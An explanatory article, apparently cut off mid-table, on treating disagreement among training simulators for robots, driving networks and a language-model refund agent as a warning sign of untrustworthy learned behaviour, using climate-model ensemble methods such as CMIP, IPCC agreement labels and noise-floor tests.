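# Disagreement among training simulators as a warning sign of untrustworthy learned behaviour

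## Simulators, the systems trained in them, and climate model ensembles

Many AI systems are trained partly or entirely in a simulator, a program that generates the situations, data or feedback they learn from. Training produces a learned system, which is either a neural network that makes predictions or a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Every simulator simplifies, and a learned system can learn behaviours that depend on those simplifications. These behaviours are hard to identify in advance. One proposed warning sign is disagreement among simulators. If several simulators of the same thing produce different results for a situation, behaviour learned from any one of them deserves less trust in that situation.

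Climate scientists have decades of practice with a similar problem. They cannot observe the climate of 2100, so they run many imperfect models of it, compare the results, and debate how much they can learn from the comparison. Applying their methods to AI training relies mostly on inference, because AI developers have no established practice of this kind.

### Why AI systems train in simulators

Robots are usually trained in simulation to save time and money and to avoid breaking hardware. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that a two-legged robot learning to walk by trial and error typically needs tens of millions of interactions with its surroundings, equivalent to months of continuous operation on physical hardware. The robot would spend much of that time falling over, and someone would have to stand it up after each fall. A simulator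 avoids these problems by training thousands of virtual robots at once. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used a single graphics card to train walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes. The simulator rewarded each virtual robot for matching a commanded speed and staying upright, and penalised it for jerky commands and crossed feet. The team then ran the resulting policies on the physical robots.

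Scientists have a different reason for training neural networks on simulators, which is that the simulators are slow. A detailed climate model can take weeks or months on a supercomputer to simulate one century. An emulator is a neural network that learns to reproduce such a model's output in a small fraction of the computing time. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, lists uses that include tuning models, estimating results for scenarios that nobody has run, and producing larger sets of runs. An advantage of emulators is that scientists can check them directly against the physics-based models they imitate, but a good match shows only that the emulator reproduces the model, not that the model represents the atmosphere accurately.

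The third example is a language-model agent, a language model that acts through software tools by issuing commands and reading the results. Suppose a company wants one to handle refunds. Practising on real customers would lose the company money and goodwill, so the developers build a mock shop as the simulator. Ordinary code tracks the stock and orders, a second language model plays the customer, and an automatic check scores how each case ends. This simulator contains no physics, but it can be wrong in the same sense as a physics simulator. If the simulated customers accept every refusal politely, the agent may learn to refuse too readily, and its training scores will not show the problem.

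### The sim-to-real gap

Robotics researchers have a measure for this kind of failure. Wong, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

where ψ is any score on which higher is better, such as the share of tasks completed. The policy has to be the same in both terms. If it completes 90% of its tasks in simulation and 60% on the physical robot, the gap is 30 percentage points. A negative gap is possible too, when the simulator happens to be harsher than the world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use the absolute value of the same difference and so discard the sign, which seems a loss, since a simulator that overstates performance is the more dangerous kind.

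The gap depends on both the policy and the simulator. Two policies trained in one simulator can have very different gaps, depending on how far each relies on the parts that are wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore distinguish the mismatch between simulation and reality from the loss of performance, and point out that a policy can transfer well despite a large mismatch if it is robust to the differences. A policy can also score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Wong and colleagues give an example from indoor navigation. In some simulators, an agent that hits a wall slides along it, and agents learn to use the sliding to get around. The correlation between scores in simulation and scores on real robots was 0.603 with this default setting, and rose to 0.875 after experimenters changed how the simulator handled collisions. This correlation matters to anyone using a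 simulator to choose between policies, because a simulator that overstates every score by the same amount still ranks the best policy first.

### Domain randomization

The common defence against the gap is domain randomization, which varies one simulator's parameters during training so that the policy cannot depend on any single setting. Seo and colleagues randomized friction, body mass, the delay between command and movement, and the motor controllers' gains. They also shoved the virtual robots at random, every five to ten seconds in the ordinary version and every one to three seconds in the hard one. A policy that keeps a robot walking under all these conditions has a fair chance of doing so under the real ones, even though nobody has measured the real friction exactly.

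A little notation shows where the method stops. Write the simulator as a function *f* that takes the current state *s*, an action *a* and a list of parameters *θ*, and returns the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

Domain randomization draws a new *θ* for each training episode, or for each virtual robot, and optimizes the policy's average score across the draws. The function *f* stays the same. If *f* models the robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, no value of the mass or the friction will make a limb bend. Aljalbout and colleagues list many such omissions in ordinary robot simulators. Most simulators leave out the drop in battery voltage under load, which reduces the torque a motor can deliver, and many model motors as responding instantly. Simulators are particularly weak at modelling contact between surfaces, because they replace the deforming, sticking and slipping of real materials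 with simplified contact points and springs to keep the computation fast.

Random shoves partly reduce this problem. They crudely imitate disturbances that the equations leave out, and a policy trained to recover from them may also recover from a flexing joint. But the developer chooses the pattern of the shoves, which may not match the patterns of real omitted effects, such as a battery that weakens when the robot works hardest. A developer needs a second simulator to vary *f* itself.

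### Climate models

Climate scientists have long had many versions of *f* and no way to settle which is best. A climate model is a simulator of the atmosphere, the ocean and whatever else its builders include, such as ice, vegetation or the carbon cycle. (Here "climate model" always means the simulator, not a neural network.) The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* explains that the program divides the Earth into grid cells and solves equations for the flow of heat, water vapour and other quantities between them. Around 2020, a typical global model had cells about 150 kilometres across and advanced in steps of about half an hour. Each run needs a starting state and external conditions, including greenhouse gas concentrations and the energy arriving from the Sun.

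A typical cloud is far smaller than a cell of this grid, so the equations for flow between cells cannot represent it, yet clouds affect how much sunlight and heat the cell gains and loses. Modellers therefore use a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the net effect of all the clouds in a cell from quantities the model does track, such as temperature and humidity. The estimate is then fed back into the calculation. Physics and observations constrain the formula but do not determine it, so different groups can defend different choices, and such small-scale processes are among the main sources of uncertainty in climate models. The simplified contact formulas in robot simulators play a similar role, but the parallel is loose because an engineer can quickly test a gripper on a real cup, while nobody can yet test a cloud formula against the climate of 2100.

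### CMIP and the ensemble of opportunity

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) makes the models comparable by specifying a common set of experiments. Modelling groups around the world run them with the same inputs and publish the output. In one standard experiment, each group simulates the recent past using the historical record of greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and solar changes, and scientists compare the results with observations. Other experiments use scenarios of future emissions. By 2020, 35 groups had submitted 89 model versions to the sixth phase, CMIP6.

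Such a collection is an ensemble, a set of simulators or runs used together on the same question, and the distance between its members' answers is its spread. The spread is an unreliable measure of how wrong the models might be, because nobody selects them to cover the range of possible errors. CMIP takes contributions from every institution able and willing to take part. This is called an ensemble of opportunity, and Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, consider even that name optimistic. Research groups borrow ideas, parameterisations and code from one another, so 89 versions amount to far fewer than 89 independent models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, allowed for this in its 2013 report by giving a probability of at least 66% that global mean temperature would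 fall in the range covering 90% of the model results. A developer who gathers the physics engines that happen to be free to download also has an ensemble of opportunity, and by the same reasoning should not read its spread as a probability.

Simulators that use the same input data can share its errors. In February 2026 CMIP's coordinating office told modelling groups that the historical ozone data prepared for the new phase did not join up properly with the data for the pre-industrial baseline. The corrected version contained about 10% more ozone, and the project's leaders asked groups that rely on those data to repeat their runs if they could. If nobody had noticed the flaw, it would have entered many models at once and could have produced a shared bias, which is an error in the same direction in all or most simulators. The spread among simulators does not show this kind of error.

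That new phase, CMIP7, is under way but far from complete. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in a *Guest post* for the climate news site Carbon Brief, expected more than 30 modelling centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data, with the first datasets due by the summer and wider publication recommended by the end of the year. The opening of the data portal slipped from 11 May to 1 June, and the portal was ready for CMIP7 output on 4 June, according to *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), a page of notices from the coordinating office, CMIP IPO. At the beginning of September, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, described groups as "just getting started" on the full simulations of the new scenarios. By mid-November, *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar held by the European modelling project EERIE, had presented findings from data already submitted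 or on the way. CLIVAR, an international programme of ocean and climate research, has scheduled a workshop for 6–8 January 2027 to analyse the simulations available by then, ahead of an IPCC deadline on 15 March. Almost everything known about the behaviour of climate ensembles still comes from CMIP6 and earlier phases.

### Why two runs differ

Two runs that should answer the same question can differ because of parameter settings, structure or chance.

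Parameter settings are the numbers inside a model's fixed equations. Climate scientists study their effect with a perturbed parameter ensemble, which is one model run many times with different values. The United Kingdom's 2009 climate projections relied on ensembles of this kind because using a wider set of models would have required too many resources. Domain randomization similarly varies the parameters of a robot simulator, but its purpose is to train a policy that works across the different values rather than to measure how much the results change. Both methods leave the equations unchanged, so neither reveals errors in them.

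A structural difference is a difference in the equations, the solvers or the processes represented. CMIP's ensemble contains many because its models come from different groups that use different cloud formulas. Robot simulators also differ structurally. Wong and colleagues cite a robotic manipulation experiment in which the choice of physics engine, within one simulation platform, changed the error in an object's simulated position and orientation nearly threefold, from 45 to 134 on the experimenters' scale. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of structural differences, because changing the engine usually changes the default parameters too.

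Results vary by chance even when the program and all its settings stay fixed. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a climate model restarted from a slightly different state produces different weather and, for some decades, noticeably different regional trends. A robot simulator run with another random seed pushes the robot differently, and retraining a policy from another seed gives a somewhat different policy. A difference between two simulators counts as disagreement only if it exceeds this noise floor, the variation within one simulator when only its seed or starting state changes.

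Runs from two modelling groups usually differ in all of these respects at once, and Abramowitz and colleagues warn that separating the contributions is not straightforward. The distinction still matters for training, because more runs average out chance and randomization widens the range of parameters, but only another simulator can expose a policy to different equations.

### Testing on a simulator the system has never met

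Another simulator can also serve as a test. In a held-out simulator test, the developer evaluates a learned system on a simulator that was not used to train it. With five simulators of the same robot, for example, the developer trains on four, measures the policy on the fifth, and then repeats the exercise with a different one left out. The natural score is the sim-to-real formula with the held-out simulator in the place of reality:

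$$\psi_{\text{training}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{held-out}}(\pi)$$

A large drop suggests that the policy depends on something peculiar to the simulators it trained in. Testing it on new random settings of those simulators could not show this, because the settings leave the simulators' structure unchanged. The fifth simulator may just pose a harder task, so the developer also needs the score of a policy trained directly in it, which shows how high a score is possible there. The choice of held-out simulator also matters. If the fifth shares its contact code with one of the four, the test nearly repeats the training. Abramowitz and colleagues make a related demand in climate science, that any scheme for weighting or selecting models be shown to work on data not used to build it.

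A policy can pass a test in a held-out simulator and still fail on the real robot. The test is useful because it needs no real robot, real customers or observations from the future, so a developer can run it where real data are missing. If two simulators' results for the same situation differ by more than chance can explain, at least one simulator is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that either is right, because both may be wrong in the same way. What, then, does disagreement or agreement among several simulators imply about a system trained on them?

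## What counts as disagreement

Disagreement between simulators can mean a difference in outcomes, performance or actions. Suppose a developer has two simulators of a warehouse robot, A and B. In outcome disagreement, the same action in the same situation has different results. For example, the robot pushes a box, and the box slides 10 centimetres in A and 30 in B. This involves no learned system. In performance disagreement, the same trained policy completes its task in A but fails in B, which a held-out simulator test measures. In action disagreement, a policy trained in A and another trained in B respond differently to the same camera image, with one turning left and the other right.

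In symbols, with π_A for the policy trained in A and ψ_A for a score measured in A, the three are

$$f_A(s,a) \neq f_B(s,a), \qquad \psi_A(\pi) \neq \psi_B(\pi), \qquad \pi_A(s) \neq \pi_B(s)$$

A difference in code does not by itself count as disagreement between simulators. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that two radically different formulas for one process can leave a climate model's results unchanged if the rest of the model is insensitive to that process.

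Outcome disagreement can occur alone. Simulators A and B may disagree about how far the box would slide if pushed, but if the robot only has to get past the box, the policies trained in each may learn to walk round it by the same route. Both policies will then succeed in both simulators, because neither pushes the box.

Action disagreement can also occur when the simulators make the same predictions. Suppose a table stands in the middle of an aisle and the routes on either side are equally long. One policy learns to go left and the other right, although both simulators predict that either route works. Two policies trained in simulator A with different random seeds could differ in the same way.

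If the starting situations, sensor inputs and scoring are the same, a policy can do better in A than in B, beyond chance, only if the simulators predict different outcomes at some point. This performance disagreement can occur without action disagreement. For example, if a ramp in B is too slippery for any gait, training in B may produce the same cautious gait as training in A, and that gait will climb the ramp in A and slide down it in B.

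### The argument from disagreement to distrust

The case for treating disagreement as a warning sign starts from outcomes, and it has five steps:

1. The simulators answer the same question.
2. Their answers are incompatible.
3. So at least one simulator is wrong about that situation.
4. The learned system's behaviour depends on the answer.
5. So that behaviour is suspect until someone finds out which simulator is wrong.

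Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and each can fail.

Two simulators may appear to measure the same thing when they don't. In climate science, for example, the IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* uses "global surface temperature" for two measures, global mean surface temperature and global surface air temperature, and notes that changes in them may differ by up to 10%. Similarly, one robot simulator might count a delivery as complete when the box touches the shelf, while another counts it only if the box stays there.

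Results can also differ because the inputs don't match. The fifth and sixth phases of CMIP used different emission scenarios, so a difference between their results for 2080 may come from the emissions rather than the models. The IPCC's *Atlas*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report (2021), therefore also compares the two sets at equal levels of global warming, whatever year each run reaches that level. Similarly, the same friction coefficient can have different effects in two physics engines, so instead of using the same coefficient in both, a developer could drag a test block across the floor in each and adjust the settings until the measured resistance matches. Any remaining difference is better evidence of structural disagreement.

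The second premise fails when the simulators' answers are compatible. Most simulators used for training include some randomness, so each can produce different outcomes from the same situation. If a simulated customer accepts a refund decision in one mock shop and complains in another, both shops may be accurate, because real customers do both. The shops are incompatible only if the same kind of customer complains at clearly different rates in each.

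The third step follows from the first two premises, but it doesn't identify which simulator is faulty. The training simulator may be the accurate one, which is why the conclusion is "suspect" and not "wrong". If two answers are incompatible, at most one is right, so a developer with no reason to prefer either simulator can give the training simulator at most an even chance of being right. With five mutually exclusive answers, the limit is one in five.

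The fourth premise is the one that most often fails in a harmless way, because simulators can disagree about a situation without disagreeing about what to do in it. Write *Q*_B(*s*, *a*) for the average final score in simulator B if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. The cost in B of choosing *a* is its regret, the shortfall from the best available action:

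$$R_B(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q_B(s,a') - Q_B(s,a)$$

Suppose simulator A scores pushing the box at 0.9 and lifting it at 0.6, while simulator B scores pushing at 0.5 and lifting at 0.3. The simulators disagree widely about how well the robot will do, but pushing is best in both, so its regret is zero in both. If B instead scored lifting at 0.7, a policy that had learned in A to push would have a regret of 0.2 in B. Checking regret is standard reasoning about decisions, but using it to sort disagreements among training simulators is an inference, not a practice from climate science.

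The size of an outcome disagreement is a poor guide to its regret. Suppose one simulator predicts that a vehicle will stop in 9.8 metres and another predicts 10.2. The difference is only 40 centimetres, but if a wall is 10 metres ahead, the simulators disagree about whether braking now will prevent a crash. The developer also can't restrict the check to situations the policy visits. For example, a robot may avoid a wet floor because its training simulator predicted a fall there. If another simulator predicts safe footing, the robot's route depends on a disputed prediction even though the robot never steps on the wet floor.

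### Measuring the noise floor

A difference between simulators matters only if it exceeds the noise. Climate scientists estimate the noise in a model by running it many times and changing only its starting state. In *A range of outcomes*, Deser and Phillips (2023) explain that changing the air temperature by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees, the size of a computer's rounding error, is enough to give the runs unrelated weather, typically within a month. The average over many runs estimates the forced response, which is the change caused by greenhouse gases and other external conditions. What remains in each run is internal variability, the climate's own fluctuation, and its standard deviation across the runs measures the noise.

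The noise can be large. Deser and Phillips analysed 100 runs of one American model, CESM2, and compared winter trends over Europe from 1972 to 2021. Some runs showed drying over large parts of the continent where others showed wetting, and two runs had nearly opposite patterns. Anyone who thought those two runs came from different models would have concluded that the models contradicted each other. For the following 50 years, the forced trend was more than twice the noise over 97% of the land area studied for temperature, but over 2% for rainfall.

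The noise estimate also comes from a model and can be wrong. Deser and Phillips compared it with a second estimate, which Deser and another colleague had made earlier by reshuffling the fluctuations in about a century of observations. CESM2 underestimated the variability in rainfall trends by more than 40% along the Mediterranean and Black Seas and overestimated it by 20–40% in many parts of western Europe. Similarly, a robot simulator with unrealistically clean sensors would underestimate the noise, and a developer relying on it would count disagreements that are smaller than real-world variation.

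For AI training, the calculation is simple when the runs are independent. If one simulator's results have standard deviation σ and the developer averages *n* runs from each of two simulators, chance alone keeps the difference between the averages within

$$1.645\,\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

in 90% of comparisons. The √2 is there because both averages are noisy, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations either side of the mean that covers 90% of a normal distribution. Take a policy that succeeds in 70% of episodes in both simulators. With 20 episodes in each, the threshold is about 24 percentage points, so scores of 80% and 60% would be no evidence of disagreement. With 500 episodes it falls to about 5 points.

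Each kind of disagreement needs a different kind of repeat. For outcomes, the developer repeats the same action in one simulator. For performance, the developer repeats whole episodes with one policy. Fixing the seed does not make these repeats unnecessary, because some driving simulators give inconsistent results when the same test runs twice. For actions, the developer retrains in one simulator with several seeds, which takes far more computation, and counts how often the resulting policies choose different actions.

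Climate software engineers use the noise floor as a routine pass-or-fail test of whether moving a model to a new computer, or rewriting part of its code, has changed the simulated climate. Requiring identical output would be too strict, because harmless changes in rounding alter every digit. Instead, as *Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes, they first run a trusted version of the model many times (151 one-year runs by default) with tiny changes to the starting temperature. They combine the output variables into uncorrelated measures and record how much each measure varies. Then they run the changed version three times. It fails if at least three of the measures fall more than two standard deviations from the trusted average in at least two of the three runs. This rule wrongly fails a sound version 0.5% of the time.

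This test is the closest thing climate science has to a ready-made check for whether two simulators differ at all. A robotics team could adapt it, but one weakness would carry over. The original version used averages over the globe and the year, and it missed a change to a parameter that mainly affects small-scale motion. Milroy and colleagues later developed a version that examines the model after only nine time steps, mainly to save computing time, but it can also catch small-scale changes that a year of averaging would hide.

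### Robust change, no signal and conflict

A developer with more than two simulators needs a rule for deciding when the group disagrees. The simplest is to count how many predict an increase and how many a decrease. The IPCC used such a rule for rainfall maps in its 2007 report, leaving an area white if fewer than 66% of models agreed on the direction of change. Tebaldi, Arblaster and Knutti (2011), in *Mapping model agreement on future climate projections*, applied the rule to eight runs of a single model, and large areas still came out white. The change in those areas was small and chance decided its direction in each run, so the rule treated chance variation as disagreement between models.

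Their remedy was to ask whether each model shows a significant change before asking about its direction. The Sixth Assessment Report adopted a version of this. For each grid cell, the IPCC compares each model's change with that model's own noise threshold, which is √2 × 1.645 times the standard deviation of 20-year averages in a pre-industrial run, where greenhouse gases stay constant. It then assigns one of three labels:

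| Label | Models whose change exceeds their noise threshold | All models that agree on the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Robust signal | 66% or more | 80% or more |
| Conflicting signals | 66% or more | under 80% |
| No change or no robust signal | under 66% | any share |

The cut-offs for agreement are conventions. The IPCC considered 90% too strict for rainfall and regional questions, and avoided 66% because it would convey weak confidence. Agreement of 80% among models does not mean an 80% probability, and Tebaldi and colleagues chose cut-offs that differ from the IPCC's standard probability terms partly to prevent that misreading.

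To apply the labels to a learned system, the developer needs a quantity that can be positive or negative. A natural choice is the difference in success rate between two actions, because its sign shows which action is better. Suppose ten simulators of the warehouse robot each estimate how a longer stride changes its success rate. In eight of them, the change exceeds the simulator's noise threshold. The success rate rises in six of the ten and falls in the other four. Eight out of ten passes the 66% test, but six out of ten fails the 80% test, so the label is "conflicting signals".

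If the ten simulators still split six to four on the effect of stride length, but only three show a change above the noise, the label becomes "no change or no robust signal". The split then means very little, since ten tossed coins land six to four, one way or the other, 41% of the time.

The two labels lead to different decisions. Tebaldi and colleagues argue that when rainfall models show no signal, planners can rely on the variability in the historical record, but when the models conflict, planners must expect significantly changed conditions without knowing the direction. For the robot, no signal suggests that either stride will probably do, so a test on the physical robot may not be justified. A test is justified when there is a conflict, because the stride then matters and a policy trained in the wrong simulator will have learned the worse one.

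Tebaldi and colleagues' own rule differs from the IPCC's in one detail: after requiring significant changes in more than half the models, it counts directions only among those models. In the stride example, at most six of the eight significant results can be improvements, or 75%, so the result is a conflict under both rules. But if seven simulators show a significant improvement, one shows a significant deterioration and two show negligible deteriorations, agreement is 88% under Tebaldi and colleagues' rule, which makes the result robust, and 70% under the IPCC's, which makes it a conflict. Tebaldi and colleagues' rule seems better for training simulators, because the signs of the two negligible changes are nearly random and should not change the label.

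"No robust signal" can also conceal a serious conflict. If six of ten simulators show large changes, three in each direction, and the other four show none, only 60% exceed the noise and the IPCC's rule never looks at their directions. Zappa, Bevacqua and Shepherd (2021), in *Communicating potentially large but non-robust changes in multi-model projections of future climate*, offer a measure that would catch this case. They divide each model's change β by its year-to-year standard deviation σ, and average the squares over the *M* models, so that opposite changes cannot cancel:

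$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\beta_m^2}{\sigma_m^2} - 2f}$$

The term 2*f* removes the contribution of chance, which would otherwise make γ positive even if nothing had changed. For purely random yearly fluctuations and 20-year averages, *f* is 0.05. If the six changes are each 1.5 times the yearly variation, γ is about 1.1. Zappa and colleagues mark a place as having a potentially large change when γ is at least 1 and fewer than 90% of models agree on the direction, so they would mark this one. They found such places on 22% of the world's land in the newest models.

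The result can also depend on the size of the area considered. The IPCC's projections of the heaviest five-day rainfall in South Asia at the end of this century show a robust change for the region as a whole, but not for individual grid cells, because local variability is so large. Similarly, simulators might show a clear difference between two strides over a whole warehouse but not on any single stretch of floor.

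Zappa and colleagues measure change against the variation between single years, while the IPCC measures it against the variation between 20-year averages. Zappa and colleagues regard both as legitimate, because the first shows whether a change is large compared with what societies are used to and the second shows whether it is statistically detectable. Developers need both kinds of measure even more than climate scientists do. Robot simulators are easy to run, and with a million episodes almost any difference between two simulators will be statistically detectable, even one far too small to matter. The developer therefore also has to set a minimum size, such as the largest regret the task can tolerate, before counting a detectable difference as a reason for distrust.

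## Tests across driving and robot simulators

Engineers have compared learned systems across simulators for several years, mostly to make testing more reliable. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier experiment in which Borg and colleagues ran one pedestrian-detection system through the same scenarios in two industrial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The results agreed poorly on when the system violated its safety requirements, so a company that used only one simulator would have reached conclusions that depended on which one it used.

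### Digital siblings

Biagiola and colleagues used two general-purpose simulators together, which they call digital siblings. A digital twin, by contrast, reproduces one particular vehicle and can take years to build. The siblings were BeamNG, which models a car as masses joined by springs so that its body can deform, and Udacity, which treats the car as rigid. They tested three lane-keeping networks, Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, which take a camera image and output a steering angle.

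In each simulator, a search program generated roads that were likely to make the network fail, meaning that the car left its lane. The team then ran each simulator's roads in the other one, so that both had results for the same roads. They sorted the roads into cells by the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest bend, and calculated the share of failures in each cell for each simulator. The combined score is the product of the two shares:

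$$p = p_{\text{BeamNG}} \times p_{\text{Udacity}}$$

The score is high only when the car fails often in both simulators, and it is zero if the car never fails in either one of them. It works as a ranking of cells, not as a probability. If the car fails on the same half of the roads in both simulators, the score is 0.25 rather than 0.5.

Biagiola and colleagues checked these scores against a digital twin of the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car, rather than against the physical car. Earlier work had found that the steering angles of three lane-keeping networks were statistically indistinguishable between the twin and the physical car. That supports using the twin as a stand-in, but it concerns steering, not where the car leaves the road. The study therefore shows how well two simulators predict a third. The team derived the failure scores without the twin but included images from it in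 the networks' training data.

The table gives the correlation between each score and the failure rate in the twin. "Translated" means that another network first made the simulated images look like photographs.

| Network and images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
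| Dave-2, translated | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur, translated | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, translated | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The product did best in four of the six cases, but never by more than 0.07, and in the last case it did worse than either simulator. A developer who picked the weaker simulator would have got a result up to 0.145 below the better one, while the product was never more than 0.071 below it. Biagiola and colleagues also tried a finer measure, how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, and took the smaller of the two simulators' values. With that measure, the combination fell between the two single simulators in all six cases. The second simulator therefore mostly protected against a bad choice of the first, which is useful to a developer who can't tell which is better.

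### Searching for failures that recur in every simulator

Digital siblings waste some effort, because each search runs in one simulator and may spend hours refining roads that cause failures only there. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, avoid this with MultiSim, a program that runs every candidate road in both simulators during the search. Each road *x* receives four scores:

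$$F(x) = \big(f_1(x),\; f_2(x),\; f_d(x),\; f_a(x)\big)$$

The scores *f*₁ and *f*₂ record how far the car strays from the lane centre in each simulator, *f*_d is the difference between them, and *f*_a measures how much the road differs from earlier ones. The search favours roads that differ from earlier ones and on which the car strays far from the lane centre by similar amounts in both simulators. It makes new roads by swapping the ends of two promising ones or by changing the angle or length of a segment.

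A failure that occurs in both simulators could still disappear if the test were repeated. One suspected cause of inconsistent repeated runs is poor synchronisation between the simulator and the driving network. In a preliminary check, Sorokin and colleagues had each network drive 16 fairly easy roads ten times in every simulator, and the car's greatest deviation varied by less than 0.7 metres. Variation of that size is harmless on an easy road, but it could change the result on a road where the car strays by about 2 metres, because the study counted a deviation of more than 2.2 metres as a failure.

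To filter out such accidents, the team reran failing roads five times in a third simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane all five times. A road where the car fails 90% of the time would meet this standard with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. For comparison, the team also ran searches in a single simulator. Those failures had to recur five times in each of the other two, which would happen on the same road only 35% of the time. MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and then faced an easier final check, which explains some of its advantage.

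The final version of the study covers three networks: DAVE-2 again, a vision transformer, and TCP, which combines the camera image with a planned path. MultiSim's rate of valid failures was on average 66% higher than that of single-simulator searches, and it found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures as digital siblings. Pairing BeamNG with the Donkey simulator gave the best results, with 99% of the checked failures valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for the transformer. A chart in Stocco's summer-school lecture *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares the 99% with 62% for BeamNG alone, 46% for Donkey alone and 90% for digital siblings with the same pair.

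For TCP, however, only 25% of the checked failures that BeamNG and Donkey agreed on recurred reliably in Udacity, even though Donkey and Udacity both use the Unity game engine. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG with Udacity, at 80%, but for DAVE-2 that pair reached only 55%, less than BeamNG alone. The value of agreement as evidence therefore depended on the learned system as well as on the simulators, and a developer with only two simulators could not have discovered this.

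MultiSim's advantage is also more in the proportion of its failures that are valid than in the number it finds. Single-simulator searches generally found more failures in total, and for DAVE-2 the search in Udacity found about as many valid ones as the best pair. Which approach was faster depended on the driving system. For DAVE-2, single-simulator searches found their first valid failure after 22–26% of the available time, compared with 35–56% for pairs. For TCP, pairs were faster, taking 31–41% of the time compared with 59–80% for single simulators.

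Using different computers may have contributed to some disagreements between the simulators. BeamNG runs only on Windows, and Udacity did not run on the team's Windows machine, so the team ran the two simulators on separate computers. The test that climate software engineers use after moving a model to a new computer would have helped check this.

Running two simulators on every road takes a lot of computation, so Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would produce different results. For DAVE-2, the training set contained 580 roads on which the simulators agreed and 572 on which they disagreed. The team tried five standard methods and chose a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. MultiSim then skipped roads for which the classifier predicted disagreement. It found about as many valid failures as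 before and found the first one sooner.

### The disagreements that these methods discard

Both methods treat a failure in only one simulator as a probable fault of that simulator. This suits their purpose of giving engineers a short list of failures worth checking on a test track. In one group of roads with three turns, for example, Dave-2 never failed in BeamNG but did fail in Udacity, so the product of the two results was zero. The network did not fail in the twin either, so discarding the disagreement was right.

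Sorokin and colleagues call such failures invalid, but that label would be wrong if Udacity were the only simulator to model those bends accurately. Their test cannot distinguish a failure caused by an error in one simulator from a real failure that the other two miss. A failure that counts as valid may not be real either, since all three simulators may share a bias. Adding simulators to the product makes it more likely that a real failure is dismissed, because a single simulator that misses the failure can cancel a warning from all the rest.

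A developer deciding where not to trust the system could instead use the larger of the two failure rates. In the three-turn example this would have produced a false alarm, so the choice depends on whether a wasted track test is worse than a missed failure. MultiSim already includes a more direct tool, a modified search for roads on which the simulators differ most. Sorokin and colleagues used it only to collect enough disagreements to train the classifier. But if the difference on one of these roads exceeds the noise floor, at least one simulator is wrong there, and testing some of the roads with a physical car would show which one. This use of the search is an inference from the study's design, and the study did not test it.

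### Several networks, one simulator

A more common method, which also takes less work, is to train several driving networks in a single simulator from different random seeds. While the car drives, a monitor compares their steering angles and raises an alarm when they differ widely. All the networks have learned to fit the training images, but training doesn't ensure that they respond the same way to very different images. For example, if the simulator never showed snow, one network may steer left at a snowy junction and another right.

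The method cannot detect an error in the simulator itself. If the simulated tyres grip too well on wet roads, for example, all five networks learn from the same wrong outcomes. They may then agree closely about the steering but take a real wet bend too fast, so that the car slides off the road. The monitor gives no warning if the images look familiar. Training more networks doesn't help, because the error is in the data they share.

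The same networks also show how much actions vary among networks trained in one simulator, which is the noise floor for disagreement between simulators. If a second simulator had less grip on wet roads, networks trained in the same simulator would choose similar actions at the bend, but their actions would differ clearly from those of networks trained in the other simulator.

### Training one policy in three simulators

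*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses several simulators to train a network, rather than to test one as the driving studies do. It trains a single policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis at the same time. In every round of training, virtual robots in each simulator try out the current policy, and one learning program updates it from their combined experience. A software layer matches friction, motor models, gravity and other settings across the simulators as closely as it can, and converts units so that a command means the same in each. The remaining differences are mostly structural, such as the way each simulator resolves contacts. Because the simulators run in parallel, a round with all three took only slightly longer than one with Genesis alone (5.0 seconds against 4.7).

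The policies learned to copy 14 recorded human motions, and failed if the robot's average body position was ever more than half a metre off. Lei and colleagues then ran a held-out simulator test in MuJoCo, another widely used physics simulator, without any randomization of parameters during training. The policies trained in one simulator had these success rates:

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
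|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

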